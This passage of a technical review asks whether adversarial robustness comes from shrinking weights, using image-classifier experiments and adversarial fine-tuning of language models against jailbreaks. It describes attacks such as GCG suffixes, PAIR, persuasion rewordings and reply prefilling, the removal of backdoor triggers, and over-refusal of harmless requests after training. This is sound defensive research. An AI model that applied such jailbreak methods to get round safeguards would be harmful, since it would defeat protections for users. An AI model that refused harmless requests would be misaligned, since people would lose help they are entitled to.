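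Adversarial training shrinks the mixture in each unit's weights. Weight decay reduces the main weight and the mixture by the same proportion, and gradient descent keeps restoring the mixture. The theorem on ordinary training includes weight decay and a cubic penalty on the norm of each unit's weights, yet robust accuracy stays near zero even with unlimited data and very long training. The prediction that shrinking weights by other means gives similar robustness is therefore false in this model.

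Robustness here also depends on ignoring weak signals, which no linear model can do. A linear classifier has to add up all 10,000 patterns, so an attack of length around 0.01 is enough to reverse its prediction. ReLU units with suitable biases respond only to the 28 patterns that are present, so the network can withstand attacks many times larger. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that no linear classifier can match this robustness. Nor can low-degree polynomials or the neural tangent kernel, a kernel method that approximates a network whose features stay as they were at the start of training. An exact formula for a kernel model's worst-case loss does not help find a robust model if every model in the family is fragile.

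The proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer, one kind of synthetic data, and adversarial training that starts from a network already trained on clean data. This setup is closer to adversarial fine-tuning than to the usual practice for image classifiers, which is to start adversarial training from random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li expect a network trained adversarially from random weights to avoid learning the mixtures.

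Purification is compatible with a penalty on the Jacobian. Removing a dense mixture makes the network less sensitive in the direction the attacker uses, and penalising large singular values of the Jacobian near the data would also reduce that sensitivity. Both accounts are inconsistent only with the claim that the overall size of the weights is what matters.

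## Experiments on image classifiers

The theory of deep networks gives little reason to expect adversarial training to shrink weights, but its theorems cover simplified networks and idealised training. Experiments on real image classifiers can test more directly whether adversarial training shrinks weights, and whether shrinking them by other means gives similar robustness.

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They usually involve an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with $\varepsilon=8/255$, who may change each pixel's red, green and blue values by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

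### Weight norms after adversarial training

For the 2026 version of *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues trained 88 classifiers from the VGG family, with 11 to 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They computed the Frobenius norm of each layer (the square root of the sum of its squared weights), multiplied these norms together and divided the product by the network's margin on its training images. Scaling one layer up and another down by the same factor, or scaling all the output scores, does not change this ratio, so it is easier to interpret than raw norms.

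The adversarially trained networks consistently had larger ratios than the normally trained ones. The product of norms was also larger before dividing by the margin, and a second way of measuring the layers gave the same result. In the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the error rate on attacked test images from 100% to about 59%, so the network with larger weights was more robust. The CIFAR-100 results agree but are weaker evidence, because the adversarially trained networks classified only about a fifth of attacked images correctly.

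The margins in the two ratios are not fully comparable. Xiao and colleagues measured the margin on attacked images for the adversarially trained networks and on clean images for the others. A normally trained network misclassifies every attacked training image, so it has no positive margin on those images. Attacks reduce margins, which inflates the ratio for the adversarially trained networks. However, Xiao and colleagues attribute only a modest part of the difference to the margins, and the product of norms does not involve the margin.

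A product over many layers also magnifies small changes. If each of 19 layers had a norm 10% larger, the product would be about six times as large. A big gap between the products can therefore come from modest growth in each layer.

Liang and Huang, in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, looked at layers one at a time, using a norm that suits an $\ell_\infty$ attacker. For each layer they computed the most that any one output can move when every input to the layer moves by at most one unit. They trained four designs on CIFAR-10 (VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and a small RegNet), both normally and with three kinds of adversarial training:

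- the method of Mądry and colleagues;
- adversarial logit pairing, which also pushes the network to give a clean image and its attacked copy similar scores;
- TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against the effect of an attack on the network's output.

In all four designs, the robust networks' layer norms were comparable to or larger than the normal network's. The overall distribution of norms increased most clearly in ResNet-18 and SENet-18.

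Both studies changed the training method but kept the same network design, so they are reasonable evidence of how adversarial training affects weights. If the norms didn't fall, shrinkage can't explain why these networks became robust. The comparison can't show whether the larger weights helped robustness, hurt it or had no effect, because adversarial training also changed many other things.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small norms may be unable to fit attacked training images, which forces training towards larger weights. This agrees with the theory for homogeneous networks, where requiring a margin on every attacked input can only raise the minimum norm. They call their explanation a hypothesis and say that testing it properly would need much larger experiments.

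### Shrinking weights without an attacker

To test the second prediction, Liang and Huang trained the same four designs on clean images with several kinds of norm control. They used weight decay, penalties on the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm of every layer, and singular value clipping, which caps how much each layer can amplify the $\ell_2$ norm of any input. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks.

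At $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $\varepsilon=4/255$, these networks all had essentially zero robust accuracy, so Liang and Huang reduced the radius to $1/255$, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-18.

| Training on clean images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\varepsilon=1/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| No norm control | 93.2% | 37.0% |
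| Weight decay, 0.00001 | 92.7% | 40.9% |
| Weight decay, 0.001 | 94.1% | 33.7% |
| Weight decay, 0.01 | 94.3% | 28.2% |
| $\ell_\infty$ penalty on layers, 0.0001 | 93.1% | 38.9% |
| $\ell_\infty$ penalty on layers, 0.01 | 93.0% | 20.0% |
| Singular values clipped at 1.5 | 94.2% | 43.2% |
| Singular values clipped at 0.5 | 93.6% | 35.2% |
| Singular values clipped at 0.1 | 91.9% | 44.1% |

Weight decay of 0.01 slightly improved the network's accuracy on clean images but clearly reduced its accuracy under attack. Penalising the norm that matches the attacker didn't help either. In linear regression, this penalty protected about as well as adversarial training, but in ResNet-18 a strong $\ell_\infty$ penalty on the layers cut robust accuracy almost in half.

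Singular value clipping is the exception, with a gain of up to 7 percentage points. The gain does not rise steadily as the ceiling falls, and in VGG-11 all five ceilings lowered robust accuracy. In the RegNet, none of the 20 combinations of method and strength did as well as training without norm control. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Weight decay of 0.00001 hardly affects training, yet the network trained with it scored 4 points higher than the one without, while ten times as much weight decay gave a score 3 points lower.

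The penalties may not have fully constrained the networks, because these designs can contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers. Liang and Huang found that the norms of these layers sometimes exploded when a penalty shrank the rest of the network, apparently compensating for the shrinkage. When they repeated the experiment with a limit on the norms of the batch normalisation layers as well, robust accuracy stayed about the same, at 39.6% for the best ResNet-18.

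Stricter control of norms across the whole network can provide some protection. Liang and Huang also attacked a published CIFAR-10 network whose design prevents each layer from amplifying its input in the $\ell_2$ norm. At $\varepsilon=8/255$, it classified 8.4% of attacked images correctly, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks at the time. Its clean accuracy was only 72.2%. The network also used an unusual activation function instead of ReLU, so the small gain may not come from the norms alone.

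The penalty experiments are better evidence about cause than measurements of trained networks, because Liang and Huang changed the norms directly. But they tested only one data set and a limited range of designs, and a penalty affects the course of training as well as the final weight sizes. Still, if small layer norms were enough to produce the robustness that adversarial training gives, some of these networks should have withstood attacks at 4/255.

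### The case for weight decay

Galloway and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about weight decay, arguing that it changes which examples influence the decision boundary. When the weights of a logistic regression are large, examples well inside their own class have almost no effect on the loss, so the boundary depends on the few difficult ones. Small weights keep all the scores small, so nearly every example contributes. The boundary then depends on the average image of each class, which makes it less sensitive to quirks of individual examples.

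Their evidence is strongest for linear classifiers. They trained logistic regressions to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s and attacked them by shifting every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done.

| Training | Error on clean images | Error under attack, $\varepsilon=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| $\ell_2$ weight decay | about 4% | 64% |
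| $\ell_1$ penalty of the same strength | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training | about 4% | about 29% |

The last three classifiers have about the same accuracy on clean images, so the comparison is fair. Weight decay removed a good part of the vulnerability, and the $\ell_1$ penalty removed more, as the linear theory predicts for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker. With an $\ell_1$ coefficient about ten times as large, the error under attack fell to 25%, lower than with adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues suspected this classifier was overfitted to one kind of attack, so they preferred $\ell_2$ weight decay, which gave moderate protection against both the $\ell_\infty$ attack and the attack on a few pixels that had defeated the adversarially trained classifier.

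The evidence for deep networks is weaker. Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer network with weight decay on CIFAR-10 and compared it with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has about 250 times as many weights. Under projected gradient descent attacks, the large network was more robust at a radius of 8/255, which is the radius it was trained at and the one researchers usually report. The small network did better only above about 40/255, but its accuracy had already dropped to around 15% at 16/255, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

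The small network had a clearer advantage when Galloway and colleagues swapped the colour values of randomly chosen pixels, an attack that requires no knowledge of the network. With 26% of the values swapped, the small network classified 63.1% of the images correctly and the large one 31.7%. They also tried a targeted attack that raises a few chosen values to the maximum. When it could alter up to 1% of the values, it succeeded 26.9% of the time against the small network and 28.4% against the large one, a difference too small to mean much on 100 source images.

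Even the large difference does not isolate the effect of weight decay, because the networks also differed greatly in size and depth. The description of the training procedure suggests that Galloway and colleagues trained the small network on adversarial examples too, for 200 of its 250 passes through the data. The small adversarially trained network with weight decay was more robust to random swaps than the large adversarially trained one, but the cause could be the weight decay, the small size or both.

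The apparent conflict with Liang and Huang therefore comes mostly from the choice of models and attacks. Both the theory and the experiment support using a norm penalty as a partial substitute for adversarial training in a linear classifier. Galloway and colleagues did not test weight decay as a substitute in deep networks under the usual $\ell_\infty$ attack.

### Kernel machines that are robust without an attacker

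Even if networks gain little from norm penalties, other kinds of model might be robust without adversarial training. Kernel machines are a useful test because the standard way to fit them includes a ridge penalty on the function's norm. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked several kinds of kernel machine and compared them with neural networks.

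As the attack grew, the kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly than normally trained networks on three sets of small greyscale images: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). One kernel support vector machine correctly classified 90.0% of clean FashionMNIST images and 69.1% under an attack of size $\varepsilon=8/255$.

Some kernel machines also outperformed adversarially trained networks. On KMNIST at $\varepsilon=40/255$, logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%. Such a large radius favours the kernel machine, because networks are usually trained against much smaller attacks. The FashionMNIST networks, for example, were trained with a radius of 8/255. Kernel logistic regression also tended to be less accurate than the other models on clean images, so part of its robustness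 may come from being less sensitive to its inputs in general.

The ridge penalty doesn't seem to explain these results. Yadav and colleagues varied it in kernel ridge regression with the kernel fixed. Small and moderate values made little difference. Large values improved accuracy under strong attacks on the three greyscale sets, but lowered accuracy on clean images. On SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, a stronger penalty gave no consistent benefit.

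The comparison between kernel methods suggests the same conclusion. Yadav and colleagues tuned the ridge penalty for kernel ridge regression, but for kernel logistic regression they tuned only the learning rate and the kernel's length scale, which sets how far each training example's influence reaches. On KMNIST at 40/255, ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 12.5% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for the logistic version. This isn't conclusive, because the two methods use different losses and gradient descent can keep a norm small without an explicit penalty.

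The choice of kernel often had a clearer effect. Shorter length scales generally made models with a Laplacian kernel more robust, and less smooth kernels also improved robustness on three of the four data sets. Yadav and colleagues also tested a method that adapts the kernel to the data over several rounds. More rounds made the model less robust, even though learning features this way can improve accuracy on clean images.

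The kernel machines' advantage over neural networks shrinks on harder images. Yadav and colleagues compared the models on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The kernel machines beat a fully connected network on four pairs, by at most 4 percentage points, but a small convolutional network was more robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks than they were. Because attacks designed for neural networks might miss weaknesses in kernel machines, Yadav and colleagues also tried an attack that doesn't use gradients. It exposed hidden weaknesses only in a random approximation of the Laplacian kernel.

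### How sensitivity can fall while weights grow

Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian in a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the Jacobian at 200 test images and at attacked versions of them. For each image, they held the pattern of active units fixed, passed many slightly altered copies through the network and fitted a linear map to the results.

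This result is compatible with the growing layer norms because the Jacobian also depends on which units are active near an image and on how the layers fit together. In a single experiment, Roth and colleagues showed the difference between the two measures by comparing a penalty on the spectral norm of each layer with a penalty on the Jacobian near the training images. They chose the strength of both penalties so that clean accuracy would roughly match that of adversarial training.

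| Training | Clean accuracy | Singular values near test images | Robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.5% | high | low |
| Adversarial | 83.6% | much lower | high |
| Penalty on the Jacobian near the data | 84.6% | much lower | about the same as adversarial |
| Penalty on each layer's spectral norm | 81.5% | almost the same as normal | little better than normal |

The penalty on the layers reduced clean accuracy by 12 percentage points and gave almost no protection. The network had batch normalisation layers, which may have undone some of the shrinkage.

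A tiny network shows how weights can grow while sensitivity falls. Suppose it has one input, two hidden ReLU units and two training examples, $x=-1$ and $x=1$, which belong to the negative and positive classes. One way to classify them is

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x .$$

Another is

$$g(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+0.5)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-0.5)-1 .$$

The function $g$ equals $-1$ for inputs up to $-0.25$ and $1$ for inputs from $0.25$ upwards, and it rises steeply in between.

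| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 1 | 2 |
| Margin on the training examples | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at the training examples | 1 | 0 |
| Margin under an attack of size 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

Adversarial training with a radius of 0.75 would favour $g$, because its loss under attack is lower. All the weights in $g$ are twice as large as in the other network, yet small changes to the training examples have no effect on its output. Both networks change their prediction at $x=0$, so $g$ isn't harder to fool in this example. In many dimensions, a network with larger weights can also have a decision boundary farther from the data.

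Other measurements by Roth and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in real networks. After adversarial training, the regions of input space where the same units stay active were larger around test images, but not around random points far from any image. The network stayed nearly linear out to about the radius used in training. In a normally trained network, the largest singular value rose sharply as the input moved away from the image.

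The success of the Jacobian penalty doesn't independently show that low sensitivity causes robustness. In the version that Roth and colleagues found more stable, training finds the direction to which the network is most sensitive, moves the input in that direction and penalises the change in the output. This is close to adversarial training, as their theorem on the equivalence of the two methods would suggest, so the resulting robustness supports the theorem. The failure of the layer penalty is more informative about the norm-shrinkage explanation, because that penalty targets the weights without reference to the data.

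### Weight decay during adversarial training

Weight decay alone gives deep networks little protection, but developers routinely combine it with adversarial training, where it serves mainly to reduce overfitting. The 19-layer network that Xiao and colleagues adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified only 0.02% of attacked training images but 58.92% of attacked test images. This difference of nearly 59 percentage points is called the robust generalisation gap. The normally trained network had a gap of about 10 points on clean images.

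Xiao and colleagues trained 16-layer and 19-layer networks against the same attacker with and without weight decay. In these adversarially trained networks, weight decay reduced the product of layer norms and narrowed the gap between robustness on training images and robustness on new ones. At the same level of weight decay, however, adversarial training produced larger norms than normal training.

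The robust generalisation gap can shrink because a network does worse on its training images, so a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean greater robustness. The normally trained 19-layer network had a gap of zero because it failed on every attacked image in both the training and test sets. When Xiao and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.001 to 0.009, the gap was smallest between about 0.003 and 0.007, but the error on training images rose throughout. At 0.009 the network learned nothing useful. Robust accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 0.0005, well below the range where the gap was smallest.

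Xiao and colleagues explain the link between norms and the gap with their theorem, which bounds the gap by an expression that includes the product of layer norms divided by the margin. For these networks, the bound exceeds a billion, although an error rate can't exceed 1, so it doesn't show that the norms determine the size of the gap. Weight decay may narrow the gap by limiting how closely the network can fit individual attacked images, and the smaller norms may be a by-product.

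Galloway and colleagues estimated the effect on robust accuracy more directly by training their four-layer network with and without weight decay, apparently against the same attacker. At radii below 16/255, weight decay usually raised accuracy under projected gradient descent by 3 to 6 percentage points, with a maximum of 6.8 points at 5/255. At larger radii, the network without weight decay did slightly better, but both networks misclassified most images.

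## Training experiments on large language models

Adversarial fine-tuning teaches a language model what to reply and makes its replies harder to change. To separate these effects, the most informative experiments repeat the same fine-tuning without the attacker. Their results differ on how much of the benefit comes from the attacker.

### The training objective

Each harmful request $x$ in the training data comes with a safe reply $y^{\mathrm s}$, usually a refusal, and a harmful reply $y^{\mathrm h}$ that an attacker would like to obtain. The data can also include ordinary requests $x'$ with helpful replies $y'$. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the objective of Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, is

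$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log p_\theta\big(y^{\mathrm s}\mid E(x)+\Delta\big)-\log p_\theta\big(y^{\mathrm h}\mid E(x)+\Delta\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a reply, and $E(x)$ is the request's embeddings. The attacker chooses the perturbation $\Delta$ that makes the harmful reply most likely, moving each token's embedding by at most $\varepsilon$. The first term raises the probability of the safe reply under attack, the second lowers the probability of the harmful reply, and the last preserves ordinary replies. Without the last term, a model could do well on this objective by refusing every request.

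Lowering a harmful reply's probability from 1% to 0.1% improves the loss as much as lowering it from 10% to 1%, so this part of the loss can keep decreasing without limit. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this part tended to dominate training and produce models that stopped answering harmless requests. They added cut-offs to keep training from pushing the safe and harmful terms too far.

Adversarial training of a linear model changes the input but keeps the correct answer fixed, so it reduces to ordinary training when the radius is zero. For a language model, a radius of zero still leaves refusal training, which changes how the model replies to unaltered requests. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a difference in the goal. An image classifier should keep the same label when the input changes slightly, whereas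 a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt.

The objective still has something like a margin, $m(x)=\log p_\theta(y^{\mathrm s}\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y^{\mathrm h}\mid x)$. For a small radius, an attacker who tried to lower this margin directly could bring it down to about

$$m(x)-\varepsilon\sum_i\|\nabla_i m(x)\|_2 ,$$

where $\nabla_i$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding of token $i$. Training can therefore improve the result under attack by raising $m$, which strengthens the preference for refusing, or by reducing the gradients, which makes that preference harder to change. Only the reduction in gradients resembles norm shrinkage, and attack success rates don't distinguish it from a stronger preference.

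### From adversarial text to perturbed embeddings

The first method to work well on language models was R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024 with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models. R2D2 trains on adversarial text, which it creates by adding a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. It improves the string with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that uses gradients to propose token swaps and keeps those that make the harmful reply more likely.

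Xhonneux and colleagues count about 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example this search produces, and one training step took 26 minutes on a single graphics processor. Their own method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), perturbs the embeddings with ten gradient steps, and one training step took about three seconds. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed roughly 700 times as many passes as CAT.

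For the 7-billion-parameter models, the radius in CAT was between 5% and 7.5% of the average size of a token embedding. The safe reply was always the same short apology and refusal. The training data had seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. Xhonneux and colleagues then attacked the models with 40 HarmBench requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request.

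| Attack success before and after CAT | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |

CAT greatly reduced the success of suffix attacks in all three models, although its training included no suffixes. The benefit was smaller or absent against PAIR.

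Xhonneux and colleagues also tested a variant, CAPO, that needs no ordinary conversations. Its loss is lowest when the log-odds of the safe reply over the harmful one are a fixed amount higher than in the original model. Overshooting this target also increases the loss, which helps keep the model from refusing everything. None of the three attacks succeeded against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO.

### Perturbing hidden layers

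In latent adversarial training, the attacker can also perturb the vectors that one layer of the network passes to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They argue that inner layers represent more abstract features than the embeddings do, so training there might do more to remove the circuitry behind a harmful behaviour. They say that their results support this hypothesis but don't confirm it.

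For jailbreaks, they perturbed the embeddings and four layers spread through the network, each layer with its own $\ell_2$ limit. They perturbed only the prompt positions. Their loss for the harmful reply was $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the reply's probability, so training pushes the probability down less once the reply is unlikely, much as logistic regression does at large margins. Xhonneux and colleagues had also tried this loss but could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

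The same method removed backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned five models, each with a different trigger, to prefer harmless replies, without using the triggers. A separate model scored the safety of the replies. With one of the triggers present, fine-tuning without perturbations raised the score from −6.95 to −1.27, and fine-tuning with perturbations raised it to 2.78. For another trigger, fine-tuning without perturbations strengthened the backdoor, but adding perturbations again brought the score above zero.

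### Adding rewordings

Slightly perturbing a request's embeddings does not cover the many ways to phrase it. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by moving the centre of the perturbation. About half of the time, it rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, known as PAP, and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. The rest of the time, it perturbs the embeddings of the original request.

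They compared several methods on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters and weak built-in safeguards. The last column gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one of seven kinds of attempt worked. Compliance is the share of harmless requests the model answered, out of 250 in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal.

| Training | Compliance | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
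| None | 98.8% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 33.6% | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 50.8% | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 70% |
| Rewordings, no perturbation | 94.0% | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 74.0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 56.4% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Each of the older methods remained vulnerable to some attack. R2D2 trained on GCG suffixes and stopped them completely, but persuasive rewording still succeeded 65% of the time. Training on rewordings alone protected against rewording but left models vulnerable to suffixes. Perturbing the reworded requests during training removed most of both weaknesses. It worked better than alternating between rewordings and perturbed original requests, which left 22.5% of requests open to at least one attack.

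The combination also worked on Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and on two larger Qwen models, where at least one attack still succeeded on 7.5% to 25% of requests, compared with 82.5% to 92.5% after CAT.

### Giving harder examples more weight

WARDEN, an information-theoretic method from Zhang and colleagues, changes how the training loss combines the examples but leaves the perturbations as they are. It minimises the highest weighted average loss that an adversary could produce by reweighting the examples, rather than the ordinary average. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the new weights close to equal.

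In the solution, each example's weight is proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$, where $L_i$ is its adversarial loss and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours hard examples. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight when $\tau=1$ and 55% when $\tau=10$. One version of WARDEN recalculates $\tau$ for every batch.

On Mistral, this version cut CAPO's average attack success from 44% to 21%, and the model still answered 95% of simple harmless requests, down from 97.5%. On Zephyr, it cut attack success from 23% to 12%, but the model then answered fewer than half of the harmless requests. With a fixed $\tau$ on Mistral, average attack success was 54%, worse than with no reweighting.

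In the linear account, the radius and the dual norm determine how much harm an attacker can do to a given model. On Mistral, WARDEN's choice of which examples to emphasise made a large difference. The radius is the same with and without WARDEN, so the gain did not come from defending against larger perturbations.

### The same fine-tuning without an attacker

Xhonneux and colleagues also ran CAPO on Gemma and Phi-3-mini without its attacker. The GCG success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini, each a change of one request out of 40. With the attacker, it fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 points on Phi-3-mini. A different preference-training method without attacks did no better than CAPO without its attacker. This is strong evidence that CAPO's gains depended on the attacker's perturbations.

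Sheshadri and colleagues got a different result. They fine-tuned Llama-3 on harmful requests paired with refusals, first without perturbations and then with perturbations to the embeddings and hidden layers.

| Attack success on Llama-3 | Original model | Refusal training alone | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Writing the start of the reply for the model | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
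| AutoPrompt, another suffix search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

For every attack except PAIR, refusal training alone produced at least 80% of the total reduction in success rate. Adding the perturbations then cut the remaining success rate by at least half. PAIR became more successful after refusal training alone, and its success rate fell below the original level only after the perturbations were added.

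The difference in objectives may explain much of the disagreement. For Gemma, CAPO's target is to raise the log-odds of the safe reply by 2, which multiplies the odds by about seven. Without an attacker, the model only has to reach this target on the unaltered request, which may take only a small change. With an attacker, it has to reach the target at the worst nearby point, so its preference for refusing the unaltered request may end up much stronger. The loss used by Sheshadri and colleagues keeps rewarding a stronger preference for refusal even without perturbations. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the experiments also used different models and data.

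Hu and colleagues separated the effect of perturbations from that of better training prompts. They used a diffusion language model, which learns the joint distribution of prompts and replies, to infer prompts that might produce a given harmful reply. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best. Their full method also perturbs the embeddings of these prompts.

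| Training of Llama-3 | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Original prompts, perturbed (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| New prompts, unperturbed | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| New prompts, perturbed | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The perturbations provide almost all the protection against Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random alterations of a request. Inpainting uses prompts from the same diffusion process that generated the training data, and almost all the protection against it comes from the new prompts. Adding perturbations to those prompts made inpainting slightly more successful. The comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on the original prompts without perturbations, so it doesn't show how much refusal training achieves by itself.

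*MixAT* reports a similar result on Zephyr. When Dékány and colleagues trained the model on reworded requests without perturbations, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of harmful requests. Adding perturbations reduced this to 15%. Both models were trained to refuse reworded requests, so that training can't explain the whole improvement.

*STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to end each reply with a token that marks it as safe or harmful, and perturbs embeddings to produce the harmful examples. In an ablation, removing the adversarial loss left the model no better protected than one with no defence. This result is less useful than it looks, because removing the loss also removed every harmful request from the training data, leaving no examples that called for the harmful label.

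### Random noise and weight decay

None of these comparisons includes a model trained with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations, or one trained with weight decay alone. Training with noise would show whether the model needs worst-case perturbations or just varied ones. Training with weight decay alone would test the second prediction of the norm-shrinkage explanation, still untested for these methods, that shrinking weights by other means gives similar robustness.

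Dékány and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about noise. They computed all the training attacks in advance against the original model, so the attacks did not adapt as the model changed. This raised the share of requests open to at least one attack from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3. Training on the outdated attacks still gave considerable protection, but training on up-to-date ones worked much better.

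The attacker's aim also affects how well the training protects the model. In another test by Sheshadri and colleagues, the attacker tried only to prevent a refusal, rather than to steer the model towards a harmful reply. Training against this attacker gave similar or slightly worse protection against most jailbreaks, but much worse protection against GCG and attacks that write the start of the reply. Since the direction of the perturbation affects the result, training with random noise would probably protect less than training against a targeted attack, although it might still protect more than training with no perturbation.

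Many of these methods train low-rank adapters, which keep the original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and add the product of two small matrices, so that $W=W_0+AB$. Weight decay on $A$ and $B$ therefore pulls $W$ towards $W_0$ rather than towards zero. A test of norm shrinkage would have to shrink $W$ itself while keeping ordinary performance intact.

After training, Dékány and colleagues multiplied the adapter's contribution by a number between 0 and 1.5. As this number rose, attack success fell for both CAT and MixAT, but refusals of harmless requests increased sharply once it exceeded 1. A smaller change to the weights therefore made the model less robust. This does not show whether the total weights grew or shrank, because the adapter can add to the original weights or cancel part of them.

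### Jailbreaks outside the training radius

CAT often made suffix and rewording attacks less successful, even though neither is a small change to the embeddings. This contradicts the strict form of the third prediction, that a model gains little robustness beyond the kind of perturbation used in training.

CAT also reduces compliance with unaltered harmful requests. In tests by Dékány and colleagues, Zephyr complied with 85% of these requests before CAT and 2.5% afterwards. Lower sensitivity to perturbations can't explain this drop, because the requests contain no perturbation. The model has learned to refuse requests it used to answer, and this learned behaviour can carry over to prompts far outside the training radius.

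The protection still weakens as attacks move further from the training examples. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, CAT stopped nearly all GCG and Best-of-N attacks, but natural-sounding prompts from the diffusion model succeeded for 88% of behaviours. They also cite translation and past-tense rewriting as simple changes that can defeat trained models. Raising the number of new prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success of inpainting from 54% to 22%, which suggests that the variety of training prompts matters at least as much as the size of the perturbations.

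The radius was infinite in these experiments. Hu and colleagues limited the attacker only by the number of gradient steps, both in their own method and in their version of CAT. A small number of steps still keeps the perturbation from growing very large, but the linear formula multiplies a dual norm by a fixed radius, and this training has no such radius.

The learned behaviour can also depend on superficial features. HarmBench requests are often commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused to tell a story when the request was a command in the same style, but would answer a polite question, even a dangerous one. A learned association between commands and refusal would explain this pattern, whereas a general reduction in sensitivity would not.

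Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to perturbed embeddings and robustness to GCG among versions of Gemma. With that correlation, their p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only four models. Both kinds of robustness could also rise together because the model refuses more strongly. Fu and Wang give a theoretical reason for the link in simplified transformers and use it to justify an extra penalty on the embedding matrix.

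### Do the models simply refuse more?

Over-refusal explains part of the improvement, because the trained models became more cautious in general. In tests by Dékány and colleagues, the original models answered at least 98% of XSTest's harmless requests, which resemble dangerous ones. After CAT they answered between 42% and 52%, and after MixAT between 40% and 74%.

However, models that refuse more are not always more robust. On Zephyr, MixAT answered more harmless requests than CAT and was much harder to jailbreak. R2D2 refused about two thirds of the harmless requests, but for 77.5% of the harmful ones, at least one attack still succeeded. At least part of MixAT's benefit must therefore come from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

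A comparison by Hu and colleagues supports this. They trained one model on the 16 most effective generated prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. At the same rate of compliance with harmless requests, the first model resisted 78% of inpainting attacks and the second resisted 39%.

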